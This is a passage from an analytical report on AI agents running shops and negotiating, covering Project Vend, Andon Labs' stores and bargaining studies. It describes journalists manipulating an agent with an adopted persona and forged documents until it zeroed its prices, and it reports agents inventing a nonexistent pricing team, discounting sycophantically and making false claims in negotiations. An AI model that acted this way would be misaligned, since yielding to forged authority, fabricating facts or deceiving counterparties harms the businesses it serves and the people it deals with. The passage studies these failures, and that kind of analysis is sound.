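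The shop as a whole did much better. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. The cause is harder to identify because the models, prompts, tools and management all changed, and Anthropic notes that there was no clean break between the phases. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, and fewer requests would mean fewer discounts even if the agent were as lenient as before. To find out what the compulsory research contributed, Anthropic would have to give the same model the same requests with and without it. Without such a test, its ranking of the changes is an informed opinion based on watching the shop every day.

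### A contract for onions

The new checks covered prices and delivery times, but a product engineer then made an offer with a different main problem. He asked whether Claudius would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed now.

Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and researched wholesale suppliers. It found bulk prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at the midpoint, $0.65, for a total of $260. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January. If the price had risen, the shop would pay him the difference, and if it had fallen, he would pay the shop.

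At $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe the engineer 400 × $0.15 = $60. At $0.50, he would owe the shop $60. If the two prices were equally likely, the shop would gain nothing on average, and it charged no fee for taking the risk. The odds would probably be worse for the shop, because a customer has more reason to propose this contract when he expects onion prices to rise.

The contract was also illegal. According to Anthropic, the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans contracts of this kind. Another employee told the agents about the law, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. Going ahead would have been a harmful acceptance. The agents failed at valuing the offer, because they researched the price of onions but not whether the deal was legal. A rule against all contracts for future delivery would have stopped this one, but it would also have blocked harmless pre-orders, which Claudius sold successfully.

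### False claims of authority

Some customers had more success with false claims about who was in charge. In one of Andon Labs' deployments, people copied an employee's Slack profile and convinced the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only each user's name, so the agent had little chance of telling the impostors from the employee. No order went through, because a person had to approve the purchase.

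In Project Vend's second phase, a staff member claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim, but mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should hold the job, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business. The organisers had to restore Seymour Cash as chief executive.

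As Anthropic's own employees lost interest in such tricks, the company lent the shop to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. The technology columnist Joanna Stern led the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the *Journal*'s December 2025 account. Nearly 70 journalists took part, and they twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by talking it into adopting a persona that suited their purpose and then by using forged company documents about the supervising agent's authority. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which all arrived and went to the staff for free. Claudius ended more than $1,000 in debt. The organisers stopped the trial after three weeks, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending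 Machine, Goes Bankrupt*.

Claudius could set all prices to zero once the forged documents convinced it that its supervisor had lost authority, so the need for the supervisor's approval evidently depended on what Claudius believed. A price floor in the checkout software would have held no matter how convincing the documents were.

A later trial went better. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo before a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that presented a request as official. This may be progress, but the two trials tested different things. An agent can refuse to buy a gun without judging whether the letter is genuine, but to decide whether to give a discount on a snack, it may have to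 judge whether the manager really approved it.

Vendo had more trouble with ordinary orders. It lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

### Andon Labs' later shops

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to full-size shops. An agent called Luna opened Andon Market in San Francisco on April 1 with a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). By July it was running on Claude Fable 5, according to *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026).

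The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks, as NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also failed to schedule any staff, and the shop closed for three days. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) put the remaining budget at a little over $60,000 after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model alone had cost about as much to use. Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

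These losses are weak evidence about how well Luna handles offers. News Anyway reports the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If the budget covers rent, the rent alone nearly matches the fall in the budget, so even a very good negotiator might have lost money.

The staff records are more useful because they show a failure from Project Vend happening again more than a year later, with a newer model. Claudius had abandoned its discount policy within days, and Luna could not reliably keep to its own rules either. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that the agent recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

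In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini model. *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. At first Mona bought too much. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

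Mona later ordered too little food. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), from a Vietnamese news site, describes a visit that it dates to November 2026, after Andon Labs had switched Mona to an OpenAI model. After the café threw away unsold pastries during the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. Kenh14 also dates Mona's takeover to June, two months after the café opened, so some of its details may be wrong. If the account is accurate, Mona reduced the recorded waste but lost sales that didn't appear in its records.

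Andon Labs has also let models invent and run their own online businesses. *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 of these web shops, run by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Together they had made only 12 sales, and with so few customers they had hardly any offers to handle. They had lost $2,742 in total, and none had made a profit.

Lukas Petersson, an Andon Labs co-founder, is much more positive about the original vending machine. Lichtenberg quotes him as doubting that humans could now "do much better" at running it. He also says that the agents do best in simple businesses, which fits the contrast with the shop and the café. But he has a commercial interest in the claim, because Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening its platform to others, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

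### The helpfulness explanation

Anthropic mainly attributes the leniency to training Claude to be a helpful assistant. After the first phase, it speculated that this training made the model far too willing to grant requests such as discounts. After the second, it suspected that the same training caused many of the agents' problems, because they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs came to a similar view after trying six models, and describes all its agents as very sycophantic, meaning they try too hard to please.

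There is decent evidence for this. Andon Labs saw agents give discounts even after being explicitly told not to, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. The agents also made things up to satisfy people. When someone asked who set the prices, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, described a pricing team that did not exist. Asked for names, it noted in its reasoning that it had none and then invented four. The shop gained nothing from these inventions. Luna was also indulgent with its staff. When an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna recorded no issue.

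But eagerness to please doesn't explain everything that went wrong. A shopkeeper that was too eager to please would have bought the Irn-Bru, because the customer wanted it. Buying it also made commercial sense, since the customer was offering more than six times the online price. Nor does eagerness to please explain charging $48 for a $25 book or the empty food counter. The prices of the metal cubes seem to have resulted more from a lack of information. Claudius quoted them without knowing the cost, and pricing improved after Anthropic made costs visible and research compulsory, with no new training against helpfulness, although the switch to newer models may also have contributed.

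Even the discounts could have a cause other than training that made Claudius too agreeable. Claudius heard from customers all day, and nearly all of them wanted lower prices, while its instructions to make money came mostly from a prompt written in advance. A model influenced by all the text in its context might drift towards the customers' side however its developer had trained it. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal was an effective way to counter this pressure. That finding fits both explanations, since a reminder could offset either trained agreeableness or the volume of customer requests.

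Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same customer messages to one model before and after its training for helpfulness. If only the later version gave away tungsten cubes, Anthropic's explanation would look strong. Project Vend compared different models under different conditions, so it can't settle the question. According to etailment, Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models earned more, probably in simulated businesses such as Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 and Vending-Bench Arena, but those models presumably differ in many ways besides ruthlessness.

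Even if Anthropic is right, training a shop agent to be less accommodating could make it reject good requests. Claudius found Chocomel and set up a pre-order service because it took customers' suggestions seriously. An agent that had learned to treat every unusual request as a trick would keep its tungsten cubes, but it might also refuse the next $100 offer for a six-pack.

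## Putting a value on an unfamiliar offer

Claudius lost money on metal cubes partly because it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. But an agent that has all the facts can still misjudge an offer, because it has to combine them into a single value and bargain accordingly. Researchers have studied this step by inventing bargaining problems and telling language models what each component of an offer is worth to them. The offers in these experiments combine items in new ways, but the models never had to work out for themselves what an item, such as a restaurant voucher, was worth.

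### A game with coloured chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a trading game that would not have appeared in language models' training data. The game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour, and knows only that range for the other players. Over nine turns, one player at a time offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90, the first can trade a blue chip for the second's green chip, which gains the first player $0.30 and the second $0.40.

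The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games and earned money according to how much their chips gained in value. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024) and groups of "Bayesian agents", copies of a program written for this game. The program keeps a list of the values that the other players might place on their chips, with a probability for each. It multiplies its own gain from each possible trade by the chance that somebody would profit from accepting, and proposes the trade with the highest result. After each response, it removes the values that no longer fit. For example, if a player refuses to give two blue chips for three green ones worth $1.50 in total, the program rules out values below $0.75 for that player's blue chips.

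The table shows the results with three colours. The possible surplus is the largest total gain that the three players could reach without leaving any of them worse off.

| Players | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's average gain per accepted proposal | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
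| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

Groups of GPT-4o agents created about as much surplus as groups of people, but GPT-4o proposers kept little more than a third as much from each trade as human proposers did. This doesn't reduce the group total, because whatever one copy of GPT-4o gives away, another copy receives. A principal whose agent faced a tougher counterparty would presumably lose surplus, but Qian and colleagues never mixed the types of player, so they did not measure how much.

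Gemini 1.5 Pro made a plainer mistake in the two-colour game. It lost an average of $0.31 per accepted proposal, although the prompt listed the value of every chip and included an instruction to propose only profitable trades. These trades resembled harmful acceptances, except that the agent had proposed them itself.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, though. Before a person sent a proposal, the screen showed what their chips would be worth after the trade, while the models had to calculate this themselves. A calculator might fix some of their bad proposals. Qian and colleagues instead tried having the models draft three trades and pick the best, which made little difference. When the models responded to somebody else's offer, the prompt included the exact change in their wealth, so accepting an offer didn't test their ability to value it.

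Another common error is making a profitable trade too early, which a calculator would not prevent. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by trading away nine of its ten red chips. On the next turn, another player offered a trade worth $2.00 that required ten red chips, and the first player couldn't accept. GPT-4o often got into this position because it traded so readily. The shop with one item left also risks selling it before a better offer arrives.

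### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that knows the counterparty's priorities should be able to get more out of a deal with several terms. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with the sale of a car. The buyer and seller, both Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiated over ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each agent had its own numerical weights for these terms. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, along with advice never to concede those terms without getting something in return.

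Each agent's score for a deal ran from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract. Without the lists, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller had a list, the buyer's average rose to 0.719 and the seller's fell to 0.402. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss could be, but there is no sign that having the list helped the seller. The results were much the same with another model, DeepSeek-R1.

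The agents had understood the lists. The researchers extracted each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning, and by the middle of the negotiation informed buyers' beliefs were correct about 70% of the time. Agents often moved their offers towards what they thought the other side wanted, but on those turns they usually gained nothing on their own priorities and sometimes did worse on them.

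Suppose, for example, that the shop with the $15 item can offer slow delivery at no extra cost or next-day delivery for an extra $1. A customer would pay up to $18 with slow delivery and up to $22 with next-day delivery. The two sides are close to agreeing on $17 with slow delivery when the agent learns that the customer is in a hurry.

| Deal | Shop gains | Customer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
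| $17, slow delivery | $2 | $1 | $3 |
| $17, next-day delivery | $1 | $5 | $6 |
| $20, next-day delivery | $4 | $2 | $6 |

Faster delivery doubles the total surplus. An agent that asks for $20 in return leaves both sides better off than before. An agent that adds next-day delivery for free to please the customer also creates the extra $3, but the customer gets all of it, plus another $1 at the shop's expense. The same happened in the car sales, where the combined score rose but the informed seller gained nothing. At these prices, the free upgrade is only a poor bargain. If next-day delivery cost the shop $3 instead of $1, the shop would end up with a $1 loss, and the upgrade would be a harmful acceptance.

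Sellers in the experiment made many such concessions. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the car model or the interior didn't recover the difference through the price, which was within $1,000 of what they got when the buyer conceded. The prompt strongly encouraged the agents to reach a deal, which may have made them more accommodating, but buyers had the same encouragement and conceded less.

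The agents also seem to have relied heavily on the first number mentioned. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the opening price strongly predicted the final price, while the weights each side placed on price hardly did. Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from an initial figure. They didn't assign opening prices at random, so something else may have influenced both the opening and final prices. If they are right, unfamiliar offers carry an extra risk, because a customer who describes a voucher as "worth $50" has supplied the only number in the conversation and the agent has no list price to compare it with.

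The researchers tried to correct the one-sided concessions with a template that required an agent to name, before each offer, something to give up, something to demand in return, and the resulting package. The agents filled it in sensibly, but the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer and seller made proposals that each made sense alone but did not build on each other. The buyer offered a 15% down payment and asked for $7,000 for its old car in return. The seller responded with a package that added the accessories and cut the old car's value back to $5,000.

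With the template, informed agents failed to agree in 20% of negotiations, up from 13%. All of these failures were missed gains, because Cosentino and colleagues had set each agent's walk-away point at its worst permitted contract, so almost any deal was better than none. This also meant the experiment could hardly have detected a harmful acceptance. The rise in failures may be due to chance, since two runs of the condition with no lists and no template had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

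Stronger models also have trouble using information about the counterparty. In the TERMS-Bench test bed, Zhang and colleagues gave some agents exact probabilities for the simulated counterparty's limit, urgency and stance. This closed 18% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's results and those of the best policy the researchers could compute, but only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the probabilities than without them.

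### Bargaining strength and the price of a house

The value of an offer depends on the alternatives, so an agent with a better alternative should hold out for more. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this when negotiating over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller could accept no less than $225,000. The researchers ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model on both sides, and compared the results with records of people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment.

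The median price for people was $230,000, the middle of the range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini each had a median of $225,000, which leaves the seller with no gain. The other two models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, had medians of $226,300 and $228,500.

The researchers then changed the story in the prompt to make one or both sides stronger or weaker. A strong seller had many interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak one had to sell during a recession. When the prompt also described the house and recent local sales, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five of them, including the one with the desperate seller. o4-mini's median should have been higher for the strong seller, but it was $226,300 for the strong seller and $235,000 for the weak one.

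To study the path to these prices, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers, where x is the round:

offer(x) = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The tanh function is S-shaped, so the offers stay near one level, move, and then settle near another. A seller whose offers fall from about $240,000 to about $228,000 has a midpoint d of $234,000 and a span b of $6,000 on either side of it. The number a sets how sudden the move is, and c sets when it happens. The time-dependent formula of Faratin and colleagues can't produce this shape, because its concessions only speed up or only slow down. Multiplying a by b, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how large and abrupt the concessions are. A negotiator in a strong position should score low, but o4-mini got its highest score as a buyer, 0.58, when it had several similar houses to choose from and no deadline.

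Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Shah and colleagues count most buyer agents' opening offers of $225,000 as a failure, but the buyer prompts they publish for these scenarios name $225,000 as the target price, so the agents were following instructions. The prompts also describe bargaining strength only in words. The strong seller has a "serious prospective buyer" but no figure for what that buyer would pay, and its minimum is still $225,000. If the other buyer would pay $232,000, the seller's reservation price would be $232,000, and a sale at $226,300 would be a harmful acceptance. But in the game as the researchers set it up, any price in the range was better for both sides than no deal.

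Neither point explains why o4-mini got a better price for the desperate seller. At least in models of this size, describing a bargaining position as strong or weak doesn't reliably move the price in the right direction. An owner with one item left in stock would probably do better to raise the agent's minimum from $16 to $19 than to tell the agent that the item is scarce.

### Money lost behind a high deal rate

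Businesses often judge a sales agent by how many deals it closes, but agents that close similar numbers of deals can earn different amounts. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues had each model play 1,800 negotiations, and nearly all the models closed a similar share of the possible deals. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3%, but Doubao captured only 52% of the available surplus, compared with 69% for Claude. If a shop's cost is $15 and its customer would pay $18, Doubao would make an average of $1.57 per sale and Claude would make $2.08.

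Doubao's deals were merely poor bargains, but the same researchers also built a commercial version with real costs, in which a deal can look good and still lose money. A merchant who buys n items at price p earns

profit = n × (v − p − c) − h

where v is the resale value of each item, c is the cost of fulfilling each order and h is a fixed overhead. Suppose a merchant buys five items at $17 to resell at $20, with a fulfilment cost of $1 each and an overhead of $15. It makes $2 on each item and loses $5 on the deal.

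In this version, GPT-4o-mini walked away too often, in 66% of the negotiations, yet 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. In the simpler version, where it received its limit as a single number, it never agreed to an impossible deal. The extra arithmetic is the most likely reason for the change, although the commercial version differed in other ways too.

Zhang and colleagues compared each agent's profit with the total it could have made in all the scenarios where a profitable deal existed. GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of that total, the best fixed rule missed 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29%. The profit margin on closed deals would not have exposed the problem, because it averaged about 26% for all the weakest agents. The missed-profit measure counts both harmful acceptances and missed gains, but a real shop can't calculate it because it never learns what its lost customers would have paid.

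### Whether better models value offers better

Shah and colleagues conclude that better language models are not better negotiators. Liang and Xu reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts, and found that more capable models created more surplus and made far fewer contracts that lost money for one side.

Their task requires more calculation than the sale of a house. A contract names a quantity and a total payment. Each item costs the seller $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 items or about 40. Suppose a buyer that expects to sell about 40 agrees to take 80 for $2,800, or $35 each. It takes in about $2,400 and loses about $400. At the same unit price, an order for 40 would earn it about $760. The prompts included the profit formulas, so the models had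 the information they needed to compare these contracts.

| Model tier | Share of possible surplus | Same share after a penalty for delay | Average rounds | Contracts at a loss to one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Shah and colleagues tested four small models, and the only one also in Liang and Xu's study, GPT-4o-mini, is in that study's weakest tier. A comparison among small models can't show whether large ones do better. Results also vary within tiers. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash is in the weakest tier but captured 98.7% of the possible surplus, about as much as the strongest models. GPT-4o-mini captured 84.6% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B 89.8%. Those two are the only ones of Liang and Xu's nine models that do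 not reason at length before answering, so what Liang and Xu call capability may largely be the ability to work through a calculation.

The studies also measure different things. Any price between $225,000 and $235,000 divides the same $10,000 of surplus, so a model that values the house perfectly can't create more of it. When the same model plays both sides, its skill can't show up as a better price either, because the buyer improves as much as the seller. Shah and colleagues treat the human midpoint as the standard, but a seller's principal would prefer $234,000.

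Liang and Xu's results on how the surplus is divided are closer to those of Shah and colleagues. With the same model on both sides, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to the strongest models of the other two companies. Capability did help within one family. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, another GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the surplus as the buyer, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. That fits Anthropic's Project Deal, in which stronger agents got better prices, but the effect is small compared with the differences between companies.

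TERMS-Bench pits every model against the same simulated counterparty, which avoids the problem of a model playing against itself. Better models clearly can get a larger share of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 3.7 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Among the leading models, though, newer or larger ones were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 66%, slightly less than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 captured 61%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4. Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, tied with the company's much more prominent Gemini-3.1-Pro at 64%.

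Shah and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too broad. Better models do avoid losing contracts and create more value when possible, but a buyer of agents can't assume that the newest model will get the best price. The advantage also depends on whether time matters. In Liang and Xu's study, the strongest models took more rounds, and they tied with the weakest tier after a penalty for delay. Liang and Xu deliberately made the penalty severe as a stress test. A shop agent can exchange another message in seconds, so the figures without the penalty are probably the better guide for a shop.

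Task difficulty seems to matter most for harmful acceptances, as GPT-4o-mini's losses in the commercial version of TERMS-Bench suggest. The café's order for a year's supply would be even harder, because its value depends on the shop's future costs. A cheap model that handles ordinary haggling without a loss could still be a bad choice for that offer.

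## Judging the other side

In the experiments above, agents knew in advance what each part of an offer was worth to them. A shop often doesn't, because the value of an offer can depend on who is making it. The $100 offer earns the shop $85 from a collector but costs it $15 if the card is stolen. The agent has to judge who it is dealing with, partly from the offer itself.

### Beliefs after an unexpected offer

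The agent can estimate whether an offer is honest with *Bayes' rule*, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers carry stolen cards, and half of those would offer $100 because the money isn't theirs. Of the other 98%, one in a hundred is a collector who would offer the same. Out of 10,000 customers, 100 thieves and 98 collectors then make the offer, so the chance that it is honest is 98/198, or about 49%. Accepting is profitable if that chance is above 15%. The agent should therefore accept and gain about $34 on average, even though slightly more than half of the people who offer $100 are thieves.

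This calculation requires knowing how often each kind of customer makes the offer, and perhaps nobody knows that for an unanticipated offer. Game theory does not supply the missing figure. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy. The shop's strategy includes a reply to every possible offer, even those no customer makes in that equilibrium, and each reply has to make sense under some belief about the customer. But if an offer has probability zero for every kind of customer, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the shop can believe that only thieves offer $100, or that only collectors do, without breaking the rule. An equilibrium can therefore include a refusal or an acceptance, depending on which belief the theorist chooses.

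Game theorists have proposed extra conditions, called *refinements*, to exclude the less plausible beliefs. The best known is the *intuitive criterion*, which Cho and Kreps (1987) introduced in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. It excludes the belief that an unexpected offer came from a kind of customer who could not gain by making it.

Suppose cafés want to buy one item a week for a year at $17 and pay at the end of each month. A café that stays for the year earns the shop $104. A dishonest café takes the first four items and disappears without paying, which costs the shop $60. If 70% of the cafés are dishonest, the shop would lose about $11 per café on average by agreeing. It would therefore refuse them all, so no café asks.

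One café then asks anyway, after paying a printer $50 to put the shop's product on its menus. The shop gets none of that money, so the menus matter to the shop only as evidence. Each item is worth $18.50 to a café that stays, so the contract is worth 52 × $1.50 = $78 to that café. A café that vanishes can resell its four items for $10 each. The table shows what each kind of café would gain if the shop agreed, with the $50 menus and with cheaper ones.

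| Café | Doesn't ask | Contract, after $50 on menus | Contract, after $30 on menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays all year | $0 | +$28 | +$48 |
| Vanishes after a month | $0 | −$10 | +$10 |

Formally, the shop should give a type of customer t no weight after an offer m if

u\*(t) > max u(t, m, r)

where u\*(t) is what that type gets in the equilibrium, and the maximum is over every reply r that would make sense for the shop under some belief. A dishonest café gets $0 by staying away and at best −$10 by printing the $50 menus, so the shop can exclude it. Only the reliable café remains, and the shop should accept. Reliable cafés would then all want to print menus, so the equilibrium in which the shop turns everyone away fails the test.

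Both kinds of café could gain from the $30 menus, so the criterion excludes neither. It also doesn't help with the claim "your manager approved half price", because typing it takes almost no effort and a liar profits from the discount as much as a customer who really has approval. Forgery causes a similar problem. A dishonest café could send a photograph of menus it never printed, much as the journalists in the newsroom trial sent Claudius forged company documents.

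The criterion also assumes that the customer chose the offer deliberately and understood how the shop would respond, and neither is true of someone who typed $100 instead of $10 by mistake. An agent can still use the basic idea without calculating an equilibrium, by asking which kinds of customer could profit from an odd offer if the shop gave the response that suited them best.

### When acceptance is bad news

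A counterparty's acceptance can be as informative as an offer. *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1985) shows how, using a problem about buying a company. The company's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the owner knows it. The company would be worth 1.5 times as much under the buyer's management, so a sale always creates surplus. The buyer makes a single bid, which the owner accepts or refuses.

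A bid of 60, if accepted, loses the buyer 15 on average. The owner accepts only if the firm is worth 60 or less to them, and such firms are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer. A buyer who instead used the average over all firms, 50 to the owner and 75 to the buyer, would wrongly expect to gain 15.

The same thing happens at every price. For a bid of b, the chance of acceptance is b/100. The firms that the buyer gets have an average value of b/2 to their owners and 0.75b to the buyer. This gives

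expected profit = (b/100) × (0.75b − b) = −b²/400

A bid of 60 loses 9 on average, counting the 40% of cases in which the owner refuses. Every bid above zero loses money on average, so the buyer should not bid. Not bidding avoids harmful acceptance but gives up a surplus that averages 25. A positive bid would be profitable only if the firm were worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to its owner.

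The parties can recover the missed gain if the price depends on what the owner knows. Suppose they agree that the buyer will pay 1.2 times the firm's value to the owner, as determined by an inspector. If the firm is worth 30 to the owner, the owner receives 36 and the buyer gets a firm worth 45 to the buyer.

A shop that accepts barter faces the same problem. Suppose its agent announces that it will trade an item that costs the shop $15 for any restaurant voucher. Vouchers in circulation are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $40, both to their holders and to the shop. Customers who value the item at $18 will hand over only vouchers worth less than that. The vouchers the shop receives are therefore worth $9 on average, and it loses an average of $6 a trade, whereas it would gain $5 if they were worth the $20 average of all vouchers in circulation. An agent that looked up each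 restaurant before agreeing could still accept the vouchers worth more than $15.

A language model can probably solve the company problem in its textbook form, which has been in print for decades. It is harder to recognize the same problem in a voucher policy, and an agent that treats every agreement as a success has no reason to check for it.

### False claims between agents

In the company problem, the owner says nothing about the firm's value, but real counterparties do talk, and some of what they say is false. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how often bargaining agents mislead each other and how readily they believe what they are told.

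The researchers had copies of the same model haggle over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, the item sold at the midpoint. Each agent knew its own reservation price. Depending on the condition, it also knew either the other side's exact reservation price or only the range from which the researchers had drawn it. Five models played 320 negotiations each.

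The results for all five models were the opposite of the theoretical prediction that an agent with better information should take most of the surplus. In theory, a seller who knows that the buyer will pay up to $2.60 can ask for $2.55 and refuse to move. The table shows the average share of the surplus for the side that did *not* know the other's limit.

| Model on both sides | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
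|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

If a seller will accept no less than $1.80 for a bag of rice and the buyer will pay no more than $2.60, an even split gives a price of $2.20. A buyer who gets 70% of the difference pays $2.04. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think this happens because the uninformed agent opens with an ambitious number and the informed agent moves towards it. They did not vary the opening offers to test this, but Cosentino and colleagues saw a similar pull towards the first number in their car sales.

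A separate model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts and rated the agents from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller described $1.95 as a fair price when its true limit was $1.29. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one.

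On the credulity scale, a score of 2 meant that an agent evaluated claims critically, and 3 meant that it tended to trust them. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. When neither side knew the other's limit, the Anthropic and OpenAI models were more sceptical, all averaging below 2.

The agents misled each other, and the listeners were somewhat trusting but still got the better prices. At one point, Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the uneven prices to concessions by the credulous side, which contradicts their own figures. Their later explanation, that the false claims weren't convincing enough to change the price, fits better.

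These results do not show that lying is useless. The researchers did not run the same negotiations with informed agents that told the truth, and those agents might have done even worse. They also report that the more honest models earned about as much as the less honest ones, but this is weak evidence because a model that plays both sides almost inevitably averages about half of the surplus. Because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's, an agent that respected its own limit could not make a harmful deal, however gullible it was.

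Harmful acceptances did appear after the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. In one version, a trained seller met an untrained buyer who didn't know the seller's limit, and the average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid. The training also made the seller less honest, by up to 0.72 points on the four-point scale. But a related version of the model, trained to play both roles, kept writing the same bland pleasantries while its offers went past the other side's limit. A filter for threats or suspicious wording would have found nothing, but a price check in code would have stopped every one of these purchases. Training for profit did not make buyers warier, and when neither side knew the other's limit, it made them slightly more credulous.

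Some agents also reveal private information without being deceived. In the house negotiations described earlier, Shah and colleagues found that sellers running on three of the four small models often revealed their reservation prices early, against instructions. A buyer who knows that the seller will take $225,000 has little reason to offer more.

### A year of dealing with suppliers

A shop agent also has to judge its suppliers, and it may learn about them only after several orders. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and some of its suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks. Deliveries can also arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. TechFeed reports that the agent starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in one run. Its score is the money it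 has at the end.

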